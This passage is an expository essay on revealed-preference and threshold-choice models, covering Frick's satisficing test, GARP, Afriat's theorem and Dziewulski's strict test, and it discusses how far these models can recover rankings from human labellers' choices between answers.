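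The table lists every menu with more than one reply and two sets of thresholds that explain the ticks. The doubling column uses the construction above with x ranked over y, which gives z, w, x and y utilities of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Frick's solution gives them utilities of 5, 3, 2 and 1.

| Menu | Ticked | δ from doubling | Frick's δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, x | w | 0 | 0 |
| y, z | z | 0 | 0 |
| w, y | both | 3 | 2 |
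| w, z | both | 4 | 2 |
| x, y | both | 1 | 4 |
| x, z | both | 6 | 4 |
| w, y, z | w, z | 4 | 2 |
| w, x, y | all | 3 | 4 |
| w, x, z | all | 6 | 4 |
| x, y, z | all | 7 | 4 |
| w, x, y, z | all | 7 | 4 |

Frick's thresholds work just as well if x and y, the two benchmarks in the example, swap utilities, so that y has 2 and x has 1. A tie between x and y would fit too.

The conclusion that z is better than w depends entirely on the threshold not shrinking. If it may shrink, utilities of 5 for w, 3 for z, 2 for x and 1 for y also fit the ticks, with a threshold of 4 on {w, y} and 2 on {w, y, z}. The assumption could plausibly fail with written replies. Suppose y cites a court case that does not exist, and z mentions that it doesn't. A user who has read z will stop ticking y, and Q will then put z above w, even if w is the best reply of all. The user stopped ticking y because z helped them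 judge it, which is no evidence that z is better than w. The R statement that w beats y still holds, at least as a statement about what the informed user prefers.

### A cycle that needs Q

With three replies, a user might tick both whenever two are shown, but only z when all three are shown. This is the same pattern as the canteen diner who accepted both dishes on every menu of two but only soup from the full menu, and it doesn't fit any monotone threshold.

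The test detects this because S contains cycles. The user accepts z and rejects y from the full menu, so z R y. But the user accepts x from {x, z} and rejects it once y is added, so y Q z. Together, these give a cycle in S between y and z. Swapping x and y in this argument gives a second cycle, between x and z.

R alone has no cycle in this example, since it contains only the statements that z beats x and z beats y. Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet showed that choices fit the general satisficing model, in which the threshold can rise or fall from menu to menu, if and only if R is acyclic. Frick generates the choices in this example from a ranking with utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for x, y and z, using a threshold of 1 on the smaller menus and 3 on the full one.

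The test jointly checks that one ranking lies behind all the choices, that the person accepts everything within the threshold, and that the threshold never shrinks. A person who fails it may therefore still have a ranking. This user may think the task is to pick every passable reply when the screen shows two, and to pick the best one when it shows three. An engineer who tested S would reject the data, while one who tested R would accept them and conclude that z is best, which is correct in Frick's example.

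A cycle within R is a much more serious failure. The canteen choices that put soup above curry, curry above salad and salad above soup form one, and no threshold can reconcile them with one ranking. Caliari and Petri cite a result by Peter Fishburn that shows the same thing without using thresholds: R is acyclic if and only if some utility function gives x a higher number than y whenever x R y. An engineer who finds a cycle in S should therefore check whether it is also in R. If it isn't, the cycle could come from a wrong assumption about how the threshold changes.

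### Occasional Optimality

Frick also states the test as an axiom about choices that mentions neither R nor Q. It relaxes the weak axiom, the condition that characterises the classical model. Take an option x that a person accepts from a menu A, and consider any other menu B that contains x. There are two equivalent ways to state what the weak axiom requires:

- If the person accepts from B anything that is also on A, they accept x from B too.
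- Adding an option from A to B never makes the person reject something they accepted from B.

The first requirement means that no option on A beats x by R, and the second means that none beats x by Q. The weak axiom requires both of every option that the person accepts from A. For classical choosers, each requirement implies the other.

Occasional Optimality requires only that every menu have at least one accepted option that meets both requirements for all B. It is called this because a person who takes different acceptable options on different occasions will sometimes take an optimal one.

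This is equivalent to S having no cycle, because a relation on a finite set is acyclic exactly when every menu has an option that nothing else on the menu beats. If every option on some menu were beaten, moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it would eventually lead back to an earlier option, forming a cycle. Conversely, if there were a cycle, its options would form a menu on which each one is beaten. An option that nothing on the menu beats must be one the person accepts, because by R every accepted option beats every rejected one.

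In the four-reply example, the user ticks w and z from {w, y, z}. Reply z meets both requirements. Reply w does not, because y loses its tick when z is added to {w, y}. The axiom still holds for this menu, since only one ticked reply has to meet both requirements. In the three-reply example, the user ticks only z from the full menu, so z must meet them. It doesn't, because x loses its tick when y is added to {x, z}.

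If a person accepts exactly one option from every menu, "at least one accepted option" and "every accepted option" refer to the same option, and Occasional Optimality becomes the weak axiom. Frick points out that such a person can pass the test only by being fully rational. When data record a single choice from each menu, the person may have found other options acceptable too, so such data need separate treatment.

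### What the choices leave open

If the model is right, the true benchmark v always agrees with S. Frick adds in a footnote that the construction works for any ranking that agrees with S. If a chain of S statements leads from x to y, every benchmark that fits the choices puts x above y. If no chain connects them in either direction, an observer can build one ranking with x above y and another with y above x, and both will explain the choices. The choices therefore determine only a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs uncompared.

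How many pairs that covers depends on how often the person rejects something. A user who ticks every reply on every menu produces an empty S, passes the test, and reveals nothing about their ranking. We can't tell from the choices whether this user regards all the replies as equally good or has a firm ranking and a very large threshold. When Frick has to pick one ranking for the proof, she picks one with as few strict preferences as possible, to avoid attributing departures from rationality to the person "unless absolutely necessary". This convention is reasonable for a proof, but an engineer who adopts it is assuming the ties in the resulting ranking, not inferring them from the choices.

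Choices also give very little information about how strong the preferences are. Doubled utilities explain any choices that pass the test, so the observer can never establish that a gap low in the ranking is larger than a gap that starts higher up. Caliari and Petri call such utility functions strongly convex, meaning that if x ranks above y and y above z, the gap between x and y is at least as large as the gap between y and z. They describe this as an important but overlooked feature of Frick's representation. The doubling is used only for the proof, so the constructed v is not evidence that everyone cares far more about the difference between their two favourite options than about any difference further down.

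Occasionally the choices do show that one gap is larger than another. Suppose a diner ranks soup first, then curry, salad and toast. Offered only salad and toast, the diner accepts both, so the gap between them is within the small menu's threshold. Offered all four, the diner accepts only soup, so the gap between soup and curry exceeds the full menu's threshold. Since the small menu's threshold is no larger than the full menu's, the diner prefers soup to curry more strongly than salad to toast. But the larger gap in such comparisons is always the one higher in the ranking, and the comparisons rely on the same assumption as Q.

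The threshold itself is no easier to pin down. The diner from the fixed-threshold example accepts both dishes from soup and curry, both from curry and salad, only soup from soup and salad, and soup and curry from all three. A constant threshold explains these choices, and so do a rising one and a falling one:

| Threshold | v for soup, curry, salad | δ(soup, curry) | δ(curry, salad) | δ(soup, salad) | δ(all three) |
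|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising | 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Falling | 4, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The table omits menus of one dish, where the threshold makes no difference. When soup joins curry and salad, the diner becomes less discriminating in the rising row and more discriminating in the falling row. Watching what the diner accepts can't show which account is right. Choices that fit a threshold model but violate condition α are more informative, because Caliari and Petri prove that the threshold must then be larger on the bigger of the two menus where the violation occurs.

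An observer who knew that the threshold was constant could learn much more. *Aggregation of Semiorders* (Gilboa and Lapson, 1995) shows that the utility function is then "almost unique, i.e. cardinal", so the sizes of the gaps are meaningful as well as their order. If a diner notices the difference between soup and salad but not between tea and coffee, and the same threshold applies to both pairs, the gap between soup and salad must be larger. With many closely spaced options, such comparisons leave little freedom in v. If each menu can have its own threshold, the comparison fails, because neither pair contains the other and their thresholds may be quite different. An observer who allows for overload therefore loses most of the information about strength of preference that a fixed threshold would provide.

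### Records with missing menus

Frick's theorem assumes that the observer knows what the person accepts from every menu. Ten options give 1,013 menus, not counting those with only one option (de Clippel and Rozen, 2021, *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*), and no labeller will work through that many. Q is especially demanding because the observer must have seen two menus that differ by exactly one option.

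When some menus are missing, the absence of a cycle no longer guarantees a fit. Suppose only two menus are on record, and a user ticks both a and b when those are the only replies but ticks only a when shown a, b, d and e. In R, a beats b, d and e. Q contains no comparisons because the menus differ by two replies, and S has no cycle. Yet no monotone threshold can explain both choices. Reply a is the best on both menus, so the threshold would have to be large enough to cover the gap between a and b on the small menu but too small to cover it on the large one.

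The missing menu {a, b, d} would reveal the problem whether the user accepted or rejected b there. If the user would reject b, then adding d to {a, b} changes b from accepted to rejected, so d beats a by Q. If the user would accept b, then adding e changes b from accepted to rejected, so e beats a by Q. Either result forms a cycle with R.

De Clippel and Rozen find the same kind of error in earlier tests of other theories of imperfect choice. Those tests checked whether the theory's rules held on the menus in the record. They argue that a test should instead check whether someone who follows the theory could have made the recorded choices and also have something to choose from every other menu. For the monotone threshold model, this means an engineer must also compare menus that differ by several options. If an option is accepted from the smaller menu but not from the larger one, at least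 one of the added options is better than everything on the smaller menu, though the engineer may not know which.

Looking for a ranking that satisfies many conditions of the form "at least one of these is better than that" can be harder than looking for a cycle. De Clippel and Rozen show that for some theories it is about as easy as testing ordinary rationality, because an observer can build the ranking one option at a time. For others, including a well-known model of limited attention, the problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every data set.

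### Whether more data would help

The record for the user with four replies is complete, and asking the same questions again would not reveal whether x is better than y. Adding a new reply might. Suppose that Luce's coffee drinker, who prefers less sugar but can't tell neighbouring cups apart, notices only differences of more than half a cube, whatever the menu. If a cup with 1.50 cubes is added to a menu of cups with 2.00 and 2.01, the drinker accepts the 1.50 and 2.00 cups, which are exactly half a cube apart, and rejects the 2.01 cup. By R, the 2.00 cup is better than the 2.01 cup.

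The cups with the least sugar have no better cup far enough away to do this, but a worse cup also works. For example, an observer can compare the cups with 1.00 and 1.01 cubes by using a third cup with 1.51. The drinker accepts both 1.01 and 1.51 when offered only those two, but rejects 1.51 when 1.00 is added. By Q, the 1.00 cup is better than the 1.01 cup. With well-chosen menus of three, an observer could recover the whole ranking of 401 cups, even though the drinker can't taste the difference between any cup and the next.

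This depends on a perfectly sharp and stable threshold, which no real drinker has. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) allows for mistakes. An experimenter draws pairs of options at random, and the subject picks one from each pair. The subject may err, but must be more likely to pick the better option whenever a pair has one. From some class of candidate preferences, the experimenter then chooses the one that conflicts with the fewest choices. As the number of choices grows, this estimate converges to the subject's true preference. The experimenter doesn't need to know how often the subject errs, or on which pairs.

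The theorem requires that a person be more likely to choose the better option, and a strict threshold violates this requirement. If a person can't tell x from y and picks by tossing a coin, they choose the better option only half the time, and no number of choices between the two will show which is better. If they choose the better one 51% of the time, the theorem can apply, and enough data will show which is better. Recovering the order of close options therefore depends on whether people's ability to tell them apart falls to zero or only becomes small.

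Getting close to the true preference might take a lot of data. Chambers and colleagues bound the number of choices needed to come within a given distance of it. The bound grows with 1/r², where r measures how much less often the subject's choices would agree with a preference that far from the truth than with the true one. If the subject picks the better option 60% of the time on the pairs where the two preferences disagree, the true preference matches 60% of those choices and the other matches 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points. At 51% the gap is two points, which makes r ten times smaller and the bound a hundred times larger. The bound applies when the class of candidate preferences isn't so flexible that it could fit any pattern of answers to arbitrarily many questions.

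The theorem also requires no "thick" indifference, meaning that wherever x is at least as good as y, some slight change to the two options must make the first strictly better. Ordinary tastes for money satisfy this, because adding a cent to the first option is enough. If the experimenter treats the coffee drinker's inability to tell cups apart as true indifference, the condition fails around every cup, because the drinker is then indifferent between that cup and all cups very similar to it.

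The experimenter must also limit the candidate preferences in advance. Suppose someone always prefers more money, and an experiment offers amounts between $0 and $1 but never exactly $0. However many choices it records, they will also fit someone who values $0 as much as $1 and whose utility is lowest at some amount just above $0, smaller than any offered so far. Chambers and colleagues show that the general problem is worse, because without suitable limits an experimenter can always find preferences that fit every choice so far but approach indifference between everything as the experiment grows.

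Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, show that an estimated utility function can converge to the wrong function even when the estimated ranking is right. For example, if an analyst divides every utility by the number of choices observed so far, the ranking never changes, but the utilities all shrink towards zero, which describes someone who is indifferent between all options. Even if a model's utility function is unique in theory, that alone does not guarantee that an analyst can recover it from a growing but finite record of choices.

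Their positive results concern gambles that pay money. Everyone can agree that a gamble is better if it pays more in every circumstance. In many standard models, this agreement is enough to ensure that once the estimated rankings converge to the right ranking, the estimated utilities converge to the right function. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) gives conditions under which a growing record of purchases determines a utility function up to an added constant. Replies to a user's question have no prices or payoffs, and there is often no change that everyone would agree makes a reply slightly better.

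## What can be tested when only one choice is recorded from each menu?

A labeller who has to mark the better of two answers records one winner, even if they found both acceptable. If an engineer treats each winner as the only acceptable option, every near-tie looks like a firm preference. Frick's test can't detect limited discrimination on such data, because only a fully rational person can pass it.

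### Near-ties settled by a coin toss

Suppose a person values three options at v(a) = 2, v(b) = 1 and v(c) = 0, with a threshold of δ = 1 on every menu. They can tell a from c, but not a from b or b from c. If asked to tick every acceptable option, they tick both from {a, b}, both from {b, c}, only a from {a, c}, and a and b from {a, b, c}. On the full menu they tick b and reject c, so R ranks b above c. Adding a to {b, c} makes them stop ticking c, so Q ranks a above b. These four menus are enough to recover the whole ranking with S.

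Now suppose the person must pick one option from each pair, and tosses a coin when they can't tell the two apart. They always pick a over c. The two coin tosses give four equally likely records:

- a over b and b over c, which gives the true ranking
- a over b and c over b, which gives the ranking a, c, b
- b over a and b over c, which gives the ranking b, a, c
- b over a and c over b, which forms a cycle with a over c

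A cycle therefore appears with probability 1/4, although this person fits the threshold model exactly. If we discard the records with a cycle, two of the three remaining records still give a wrong ranking.

Longer lists make cycles more likely. With ten options valued from 9 down to 0 and the same threshold, the person tosses a coin for each of the nine neighbouring pairs. A cycle appears whenever the worse option wins two neighbouring pairs in a row, which happens with probability 423/512, or about 83%.

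Asking the same questions many times and keeping the majority winner doesn't help either. With an odd number of repetitions, the majority choices among three options still form a cycle a quarter of the time. A majority vote discards the useful information, which is how evenly the answers split.

### Asking for the whole acceptable set

An engineer collecting new data can ask people to tick everything they find acceptable, but it is hard to give them a reason to do it properly. Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, paid subjects a small bonus for each option they ticked, then gave them one of the ticked options, drawn at random. The options were four paid tasks: adding numbers, correcting spelling, remembering letters and copying letters. Subjects chose from all 11 menus of two or more tasks, once with no bonus and once with a bonus of up to one cent per menu.

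Without a bonus, someone who is indifferent between two tasks has no reason to tick both, so they may tick too few. With a bonus, they may tick a slightly worse task for the extra money. Under Bouacida's assumptions, the acceptable set lies between the set ticked without a bonus and the set ticked with one. The two sets were the same on every menu for 18% of subjects, and they bounded the acceptable sets of another 40%.

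More than half of the recorded choices contained several tasks. When there was no bonus, only 15% of subjects ticked a single task every time. A model of the kind Frick and Tyson study, with a single ranking and a choice rule that varies with the menu, explained 96% of the choices. Models with a fixed just-noticeable difference explained only slightly more than the classical model.

Bouacida also made 51 people choose exactly one task from each menu, and 57% of them satisfied the weak axiom, compared with 40% of subjects with the one-cent bonus. Forced choice may have made people look more classical than they were, perhaps because they settled near-ties by habit. If the person in the example always favoured b because it was familiar, they would pick b over both a and c, and their record would never contain a cycle.

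*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) replaces the bonus with a chance to reconsider. Subjects choose one or more items from each menu, and at the end they see one randomly selected menu again. If they now want an item they hadn't chosen, they receive it with less cash. Someone who is indifferent between all the items on a menu therefore loses nothing by choosing them all, because they keep the full cash payment whichever item they want later.

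### Inferring the acceptable set from repeated choices

Neither design helps with data that someone has already collected. But if a person chose from the same menu several times, an observer can estimate which options they find acceptable. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021), in *Inferential Choice Theory*, begin with an ideal case in which the observer knows the probability P(x, A) that the person chooses x from menu A. The observer counts x as acceptable if

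P(x, A) ≥ λ × the highest probability of any option in A

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the observer picks. If λ is 0.5, an option counts when the person chooses it at least half as often as their most frequent choice. If λ is 1, only the most frequent choice counts, along with any exact ties. If λ is 0, everything the person ever chooses counts, but nothing that they never choose. On a menu of two, the rule requires a probability of at least λ/(1 + λ), which is a third when λ is 0.5.

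Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that these are the only rules with four properties they consider reasonable. The most debatable property resembles an assumption in Luce's 1959 model. For example, it requires that if a person chooses x a third as often as their favourite, both from a long menu and from a menu of only those two, then x must count as acceptable on both menus or on neither.

Real records have only a few repetitions, so the observer must also allow for chance. The observer presumes that an option is acceptable and excludes it only if the person chose it too rarely for chance to be a likely explanation. For a menu of two options seen n times, the observer excludes any option chosen w times or fewer, where w is the largest number such that an option with probability exactly λ/(1 + λ) would be chosen w times or fewer at most 5% of the time.

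| λ | Cut-off with 6 repetitions | With 20 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 18 |

Suppose the coin-tossing person sees each of the three pairs 20 times, and the observer sets λ to 1. The pairs produce a cycle only if a drops out of the acceptable set for {a, b} and b drops out of the set for {b, c}. Each has about a 2% chance, so the probability of a cycle falls from one in four to about one in 2,300. The pairs alone show only that a beats c. If the observer also repeats the full menu and correctly infers that the person accepts a and b from it, S recovers the whole ranking again. That takes 80 answers for three options. Ten options would need 900 answers for the pairs alone.

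Fewer repetitions make the method very lenient. With six, a single stray choice makes an option acceptable, whatever the value of λ. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that treating every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive" (quoted in Dohmen and Gerasimou, *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, 2024). If an observer infers that a person accepts nearly everything, S will be nearly empty.

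The method also assumes that repetitions are independent and that the person's probabilities stay the same. Dohmen and Gerasimou give a reason to doubt this. They had 308 people in Britain and Germany choose from each of 15 menus of money lotteries five times, without feedback. In the last round, 57.5% of them chose as if maximising a utility function with no ties, nearly twice the share in the first round. Early choices may therefore be worse evidence than late ones. A labeller who sees the same two answers for the twentieth time may also just remember what they said before.

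Choosing λ is harder, because λ determines whether an uncommon choice is treated as a mistake or as a sign of a near-tie. Balakrishnan and colleagues applied the method to 26 people who chose between Tversky's gambles, eight in his 1969 experiment and 18 in a later replication. As λ rose from 0 to 1, the share of people whose inferred choices satisfied the weak axiom fell from 58% to 31%, so the choice of λ can determine whether most of the group looks rational.

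The weak axiom is also the wrong test for people who choose by thresholds. In a 1972 experiment by Tversky, one subject choosing between gambles chose x over z 7 times in 20, and chose y and z equally often when offered that pair. From all three, the subject chose x twice, y 13 times and z 15 times. With λ at 0.6, the method infers that the subject accepts both gambles from each of these pairs, but only y and z from the full menu. Balakrishnan and colleagues count this as a violation of the weak axiom.

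It might be exactly the pattern of a, b and c, with y as the best gamble, then z, then x, but that depends on the pair {x, y}, which Tversky did not report. If the subject would accept only y from that pair, a fixed threshold explains all the choices. If they would accept both, S contains a cycle. Adding y to {x, z} removes x, so y beats z, and adding z to {x, y} also removes x, so z beats y.

### GARP and Afriat's theorem

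Most records list only the menus and the option the person chose from each, without ticks or repetitions. Economists who study shopping usually work with lists like this. One conclusion they draw is weak revealed preference. If the person chose x when y was available, they write x R* y and conclude that u(x) ≥ u(y). Frick's R, by contrast, requires the observer to know that the person found y unacceptable.

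Strict revealed preference, written P*, needs a further assumption, usually that shoppers prefer more to less. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on basket x when basket y costs $8. For the same $10, they could have bought y plus a little more of everything, which would have been better than y. Since they chose x instead, x must be strictly better than y, so x P* y.

GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, allows cycles of weak preferences but no cycle that contains a strict one. Anyone who maximises a utility function and prefers more to less must satisfy it, because going around a cycle with a strict preference would mean that utility fell at least once and never rose, but still returned to its starting value, which is impossible.

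Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. Let xₜ be the basket bought on day t at prices pₜ, and let pₜ·x be the cost of any basket x at those prices. As Dziewulski and colleagues present the theorem, the following are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers μₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + μₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every pair of days s and t.
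- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase.

The numbers in the second statement are enough to build the utility function in the third. For any basket x, let U(x) be the smallest value of uₜ + μₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) over all days t. The inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) = uₜ. If a basket costs no more than xₜ on day t, the term in brackets is zero or negative, so the basket's utility is at most uₜ. The shopper therefore bought the best basket they could afford each day.

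A computer can quickly find these numbers or show that none exist. By the theorem, any finite list of purchases that satisfies GARP fits some concave utility, which roughly means one that favors mixtures. Such a list therefore can't show that a shopper's utility isn't concave.

### Trusting only strict preferences

GARP relies on weak revealed preference, which can easily be misleading when a person has a threshold. If they can't tell x from y, they may choose x even though y is better. *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation* (Dziewulski, 2022) therefore requires only that P* have no cycles.

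The observer first decides which options are clearly better than which others, where z ▷ y means that z is clearly better than y. No option can be clearly better than itself, and the relation must be transitive. Dziewulski assumes that people never accept an option when something clearly better is on the menu. The relation x P* y means that the person chose x from a menu containing some z with z ▷ y, whether or not y was also on that menu.

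Dziewulski proves that P* has no cycle if and only if some utility function u and thresholds δ(y), none of them negative, satisfy

u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y)

whenever the person chose x from a menu containing y. The thresholds must also be small enough that the person never accepts an option alongside a clearly better one. Without that condition, large thresholds would explain any record. The theorem needs a technical assumption about ▷ that always holds when the options are finite in number. Dziewulski calls the model approximate utility maximisation. Its threshold depends on the option the person passed up, whereas in Frick's model it depends on the menu.

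It takes only two steps to show that P* agrees with u. Suppose the person chose x from a menu containing z, and z ▷ y. Choosing x over z means that u(x) ≥ u(z) − δ(z). Because z is clearly better than y, the person would reject y if offered only those two, so u(z) − δ(z) > u(y). Together,

u(x) ≥ u(z) − δ(z) > u(y)

and a cycle in P* would require some option to have a higher utility than itself.

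For the converse, suppose P* has no cycle. Adding ▷ to P* cannot create one, so some u agrees with both relations. Set δ(y) to the largest amount by which u(y) exceeded the utility of an option that the person chose when y was available, or to zero if it never did. These thresholds explain every choice and exclude clearly worse options. If y ▷ w and the person once chose x over y, then x P* w, so w is further below y than x is. Since this holds for every such x, w lies outside y's threshold.

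P* is just as reliable for people who fit Frick's monotone threshold model, as long as they never accept an option when a clearly better one is on the menu. Suppose such a person chooses x from a menu containing z, and z ▷ y. If we add y to the menu, they must reject it, so the best option is the same as before and y falls short of it by more than the new threshold. The new threshold is at least as large as the old one, and x fell short of the best option by no more than the old threshold. Therefore v(x) > v(y), as in the other model, and the engineer doesn't have to know which of the two models is right.

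### What the strict test recovers

In the earlier example of the person who tosses coins, suppose the observer knows only that a is clearly better than c. Each row of the table has probability 1/4, and the person always chooses a from {a, c}.

| Chosen from {a, b} | Chosen from {b, c} | GARP | False conclusions from R* | Conclusions from P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | passes | none | a above c |
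| a | c | passes | c at least as good as b | a above c |
| b | b | passes | b at least as good as a | a and b above c |
| b | c | fails | both of these | a and b above c |

This person always passes the strict test, and every conclusion it yields is true. The observer learns more when the person picks b, the worse option, over a, because this shows that b is close enough to a to be chosen instead, while c is not.

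None of these records determines the order of a and b, but a choice involving another option could. Suppose d has a utility of 2.5, and the observer knows that d is clearly better than b. The person can't tell a from d, so about half the time they will pick a from {a, d}, which gives a P* b.

Dziewulski shows exactly how much of a ranking the observer can recover. An option y is revealed better than x if y ▷ x, if a chain of P* statements leads from y to x, or if y is clearly better than some option from which such a chain leads to x. In these cases, every utility function that fits the record places y above x. If y is not revealed better than x, some utility function that also fits the record places x strictly above y, so the observer would need further data or assumptions to conclude that y ranks above x.

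Dziewulski also gives an example with two shopping budgets, adapted here to use whole numbers and fruit. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $6 on three pears. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and pears $1, and the shopper spends $6 on two apples and two pears. Monday's basket would have cost only $3 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's basket is strictly revealed preferred to it. But Tuesday's basket would have cost exactly $6 on Monday, so Monday's basket is weakly revealed preferred to Tuesday's. These two preferences together violate GARP. P* still has no cycle, because only one of them is strict, and the observer can conclude that the shopper likes Tuesday's basket better.

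In this example, any basket with more of both fruits counts as clearly better, however small the difference. The shopper passed up Tuesday's basket on Monday for a worse one, so their threshold for Tuesday's basket must be positive. But they must also notice if someone removes a sliver of each fruit from it. Only a utility function that jumps at that basket can satisfy both requirements.

A more believable relation would require a noticeable margin, such as at least 10% more of one fruit and no less of the other. Dziewulski shows that a suitable margin removes the need for the jump, and that the critical cost-efficiency index, a common measure of how badly purchases violate GARP, corresponds to such a margin.

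### What could count as clearly better in value data?

If the observer declares nothing clearly better than anything else, P* is empty and every record passes. Each added comparison makes the test stricter and lets the observer recover more of the ranking, but a false one can make a good record fail. In the example, declaring b clearly better than c would be a mistake, because the person can't tell them apart. If they picked c over b, c would be revealed strictly better than itself, so the record would fail.

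Dziewulski suggests relations for goods and gambles, such as having more of every good, or having a better chance of winning at least any given amount. People's choices can violate even these when the differences are small, so the relation should include a margin. Dziewulski cites a 2022 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck in which 90% of subjects said they wanted to follow the rule about gambles, and 85% of those then broke it at least once.

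Dziewulski doesn't discuss written answers or moral choices, so what follows is inference. For a factual question, an engineer could make a clearly worse copy of an answer by changing its conclusion to an obviously false one. For choices between policies, one policy might count as clearly better if it makes some people much better off and nobody worse off. The engineer could then show each such pair to people whose choices aren't being tested, and keep the pair only if nearly all of them chose as expected. If the relation were instead derived from the choices being tested, those choices would be partly guaranteed to pass.

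Such pairs would allow a very short test. Suppose A+ is clearly better than A, and B+ is clearly better than B. A labeller picks A over B+, then picks B over A+. The first choice implies that A is better than B, and the second implies the opposite. A near-tie between A and B can't explain this, because each time the labeller rejected an improved version of the other answer.

Dziewulski uses the same pattern to separate approximate utility maximisation from general satisficing, in which the pass mark can vary freely from menu to menu. A satisficer who ranks the answers A+, A, B+, B could produce this pattern by being strict on the first menu and lenient on the second. So even this failure rules out every ranking only if the labeller has the kind of threshold that Dziewulski or Frick describes and the two "clearly better" judgements are right.

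Those judgements bring the engineer's own values into the inference. Suppose the engineer decides that polite answers are clearly better than blunt ones, but a labeller prefers blunt answers. The labeller may fail the test despite choosing consistently. Passing could be worse, because every ranking that fits the model must place the polite version of an answer above the blunt one, even if the labeller never compared them. For value learning, a short list of comparisons that the labellers themselves accept seems safer than a long list that makes the test more powerful.

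## How inconsistent must choices be before the test means something?

Mistakes can cause cycles, as can near-ties. A labeller who can easily tell two answers apart will still sometimes misread one or click the wrong button. If a single cycle is enough to fail the test, nearly everyone will fail once the record is long enough, including people with a clear ranking.

### How often slips produce a cycle

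Suppose someone ranks soup above curry and curry above salad, has no trouble telling them apart, and sees each of the three pairs once. On each pair they pick the worse dish with probability e, independently of the other pairs. Only two of the eight possible records form a cycle. Either the person errs on soup against salad and nowhere else, which has probability e(1 − e)², or they get that pair right and err on the other two, which has probability e²(1 − e). Together,

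e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

If the person errs on one pair in ten, the probability of a cycle in a single triple is 0.09. Over 30 separate triples, the chance of avoiding a cycle is 0.91³⁰, or about 6%, so about 94% of people with a perfect ranking and this error rate would fail the test. Even with an error rate of one in a hundred pairs, about 26% would fail.

Dembo (2019) proves in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data* that if a person chooses from randomly drawn menus and errs at any fixed rate above zero, the probability of passing the test falls towards zero as the choices accumulate. The proof divides a record of n choices into n/2 separate pairs. Each pair has some probability a, less than 1, of containing no contradiction, so the whole record passes with probability at most a^(n/2).

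A short record has the opposite problem. Someone who decides every pair by tossing a coin has an e of 0.5, but produces a cycle in a single triple only 25% of the time, and so passes the test 75% of the time. In statistical terms, the test has low power, meaning it is unlikely to detect the people it is supposed to detect.

The test also misses most individual mistakes. With an error rate of 10%, about 27% of triples contain at least one mistake, but only 9% contain a cycle. In the other 18% of triples, the mistakes produce a consistent but wrong ranking, so about a fifth of the triples that pass the test are wrong.

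### Counting cycles

Counting cycles distinguishes people with a clear ranking from people who choose by coin toss much better than a single pass-or-fail verdict does. Over 30 triples, someone with a clear ranking and a 10% error rate produces 2.7 cycles on average, while a coin-tosser produces 7.5. The table gives the share of each group that would fail under different rules.

| Separate triples | Rule for failing | Clear ranking, 10% errors | Coin-tosser |
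|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any cycle | 9% | 25% |
| 10 | any cycle | 61% | 94% |
| 30 | any cycle | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 6 or more cycles | 5% | 80% |
| 100 | 16 or more cycles | 2% | 99% |

When any cycle means failure, more data make the false alarms worse. With a sensible cut-off, more data reduce both kinds of error.

The count also gives a rough estimate of the error rate, e. If 3 triples out of 30 are cyclic, solving e(1 − e) = 0.1 gives an e of about 11%. The largest possible value of e(1 − e) is a quarter, which occurs when the person chooses by coin toss. The expected share of cyclic triples stays within this limit even if the error rate varies between pairs, as long as no rate exceeds one half and the person errs least on the pair that is furthest apart. A share well above a quarter in a long record therefore suggests that the person is following a rule that generates cycles.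 Tversky's subjects were probably doing this when about 31% of their triples of college applicants were intransitive.

These figures assume that no two triples share a pair. If an engineer instead asks about every pair among ten answers, a single slip between the best and worst answers creates eight three-answer cycles, one with each answer in between, while a slip between neighbours in the ranking creates none. The smallest number of choices that would have to change to remove all the cycles is then a more informative measure. For the slip between the best and worst answers, that number is one.

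### The critical cost-efficiency index

Economists who study purchases know the prices, so they can measure how large violations are as well as how often they occur. Their usual measure is Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index. For a given fraction k, basket x counts as revealed preferred to basket y only if y would have cost at most k times what the shopper spent on x. A lower k leaves fewer revealed preferences and so fewer cycles. The index is the highest k at which the remaining preferences satisfy GARP, the no-cycle condition for purchases (or, if there is no highest k, the limit these values approach).

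Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 on Monday, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and pears $1, and the shopper spends $10 on four apples and two pears. Each basket would have cost $8 on the day the shopper bought the other one, so each is strictly preferred to the other. If we shrink both budgets to $9, the contradiction remains, because $8 is still less than $9. At $8, each basket costs exactly the other day's budget, so both preferences become weak, GARP holds, and the index is 0.8.

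Removing any one link breaks a cycle, so the index for two contradictory purchases depends only on the weaker contradiction. It can therefore be high even when the other contradiction is large. The earlier shopper, who bought three pears on Monday and two apples and two pears on Tuesday, violates GARP. But Tuesday's basket would have cost $6 on Monday, exactly what the shopper spent that day, so one of the two preferences is only weak and the index is a perfect 1.

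### Wasted money or imperfect discrimination?

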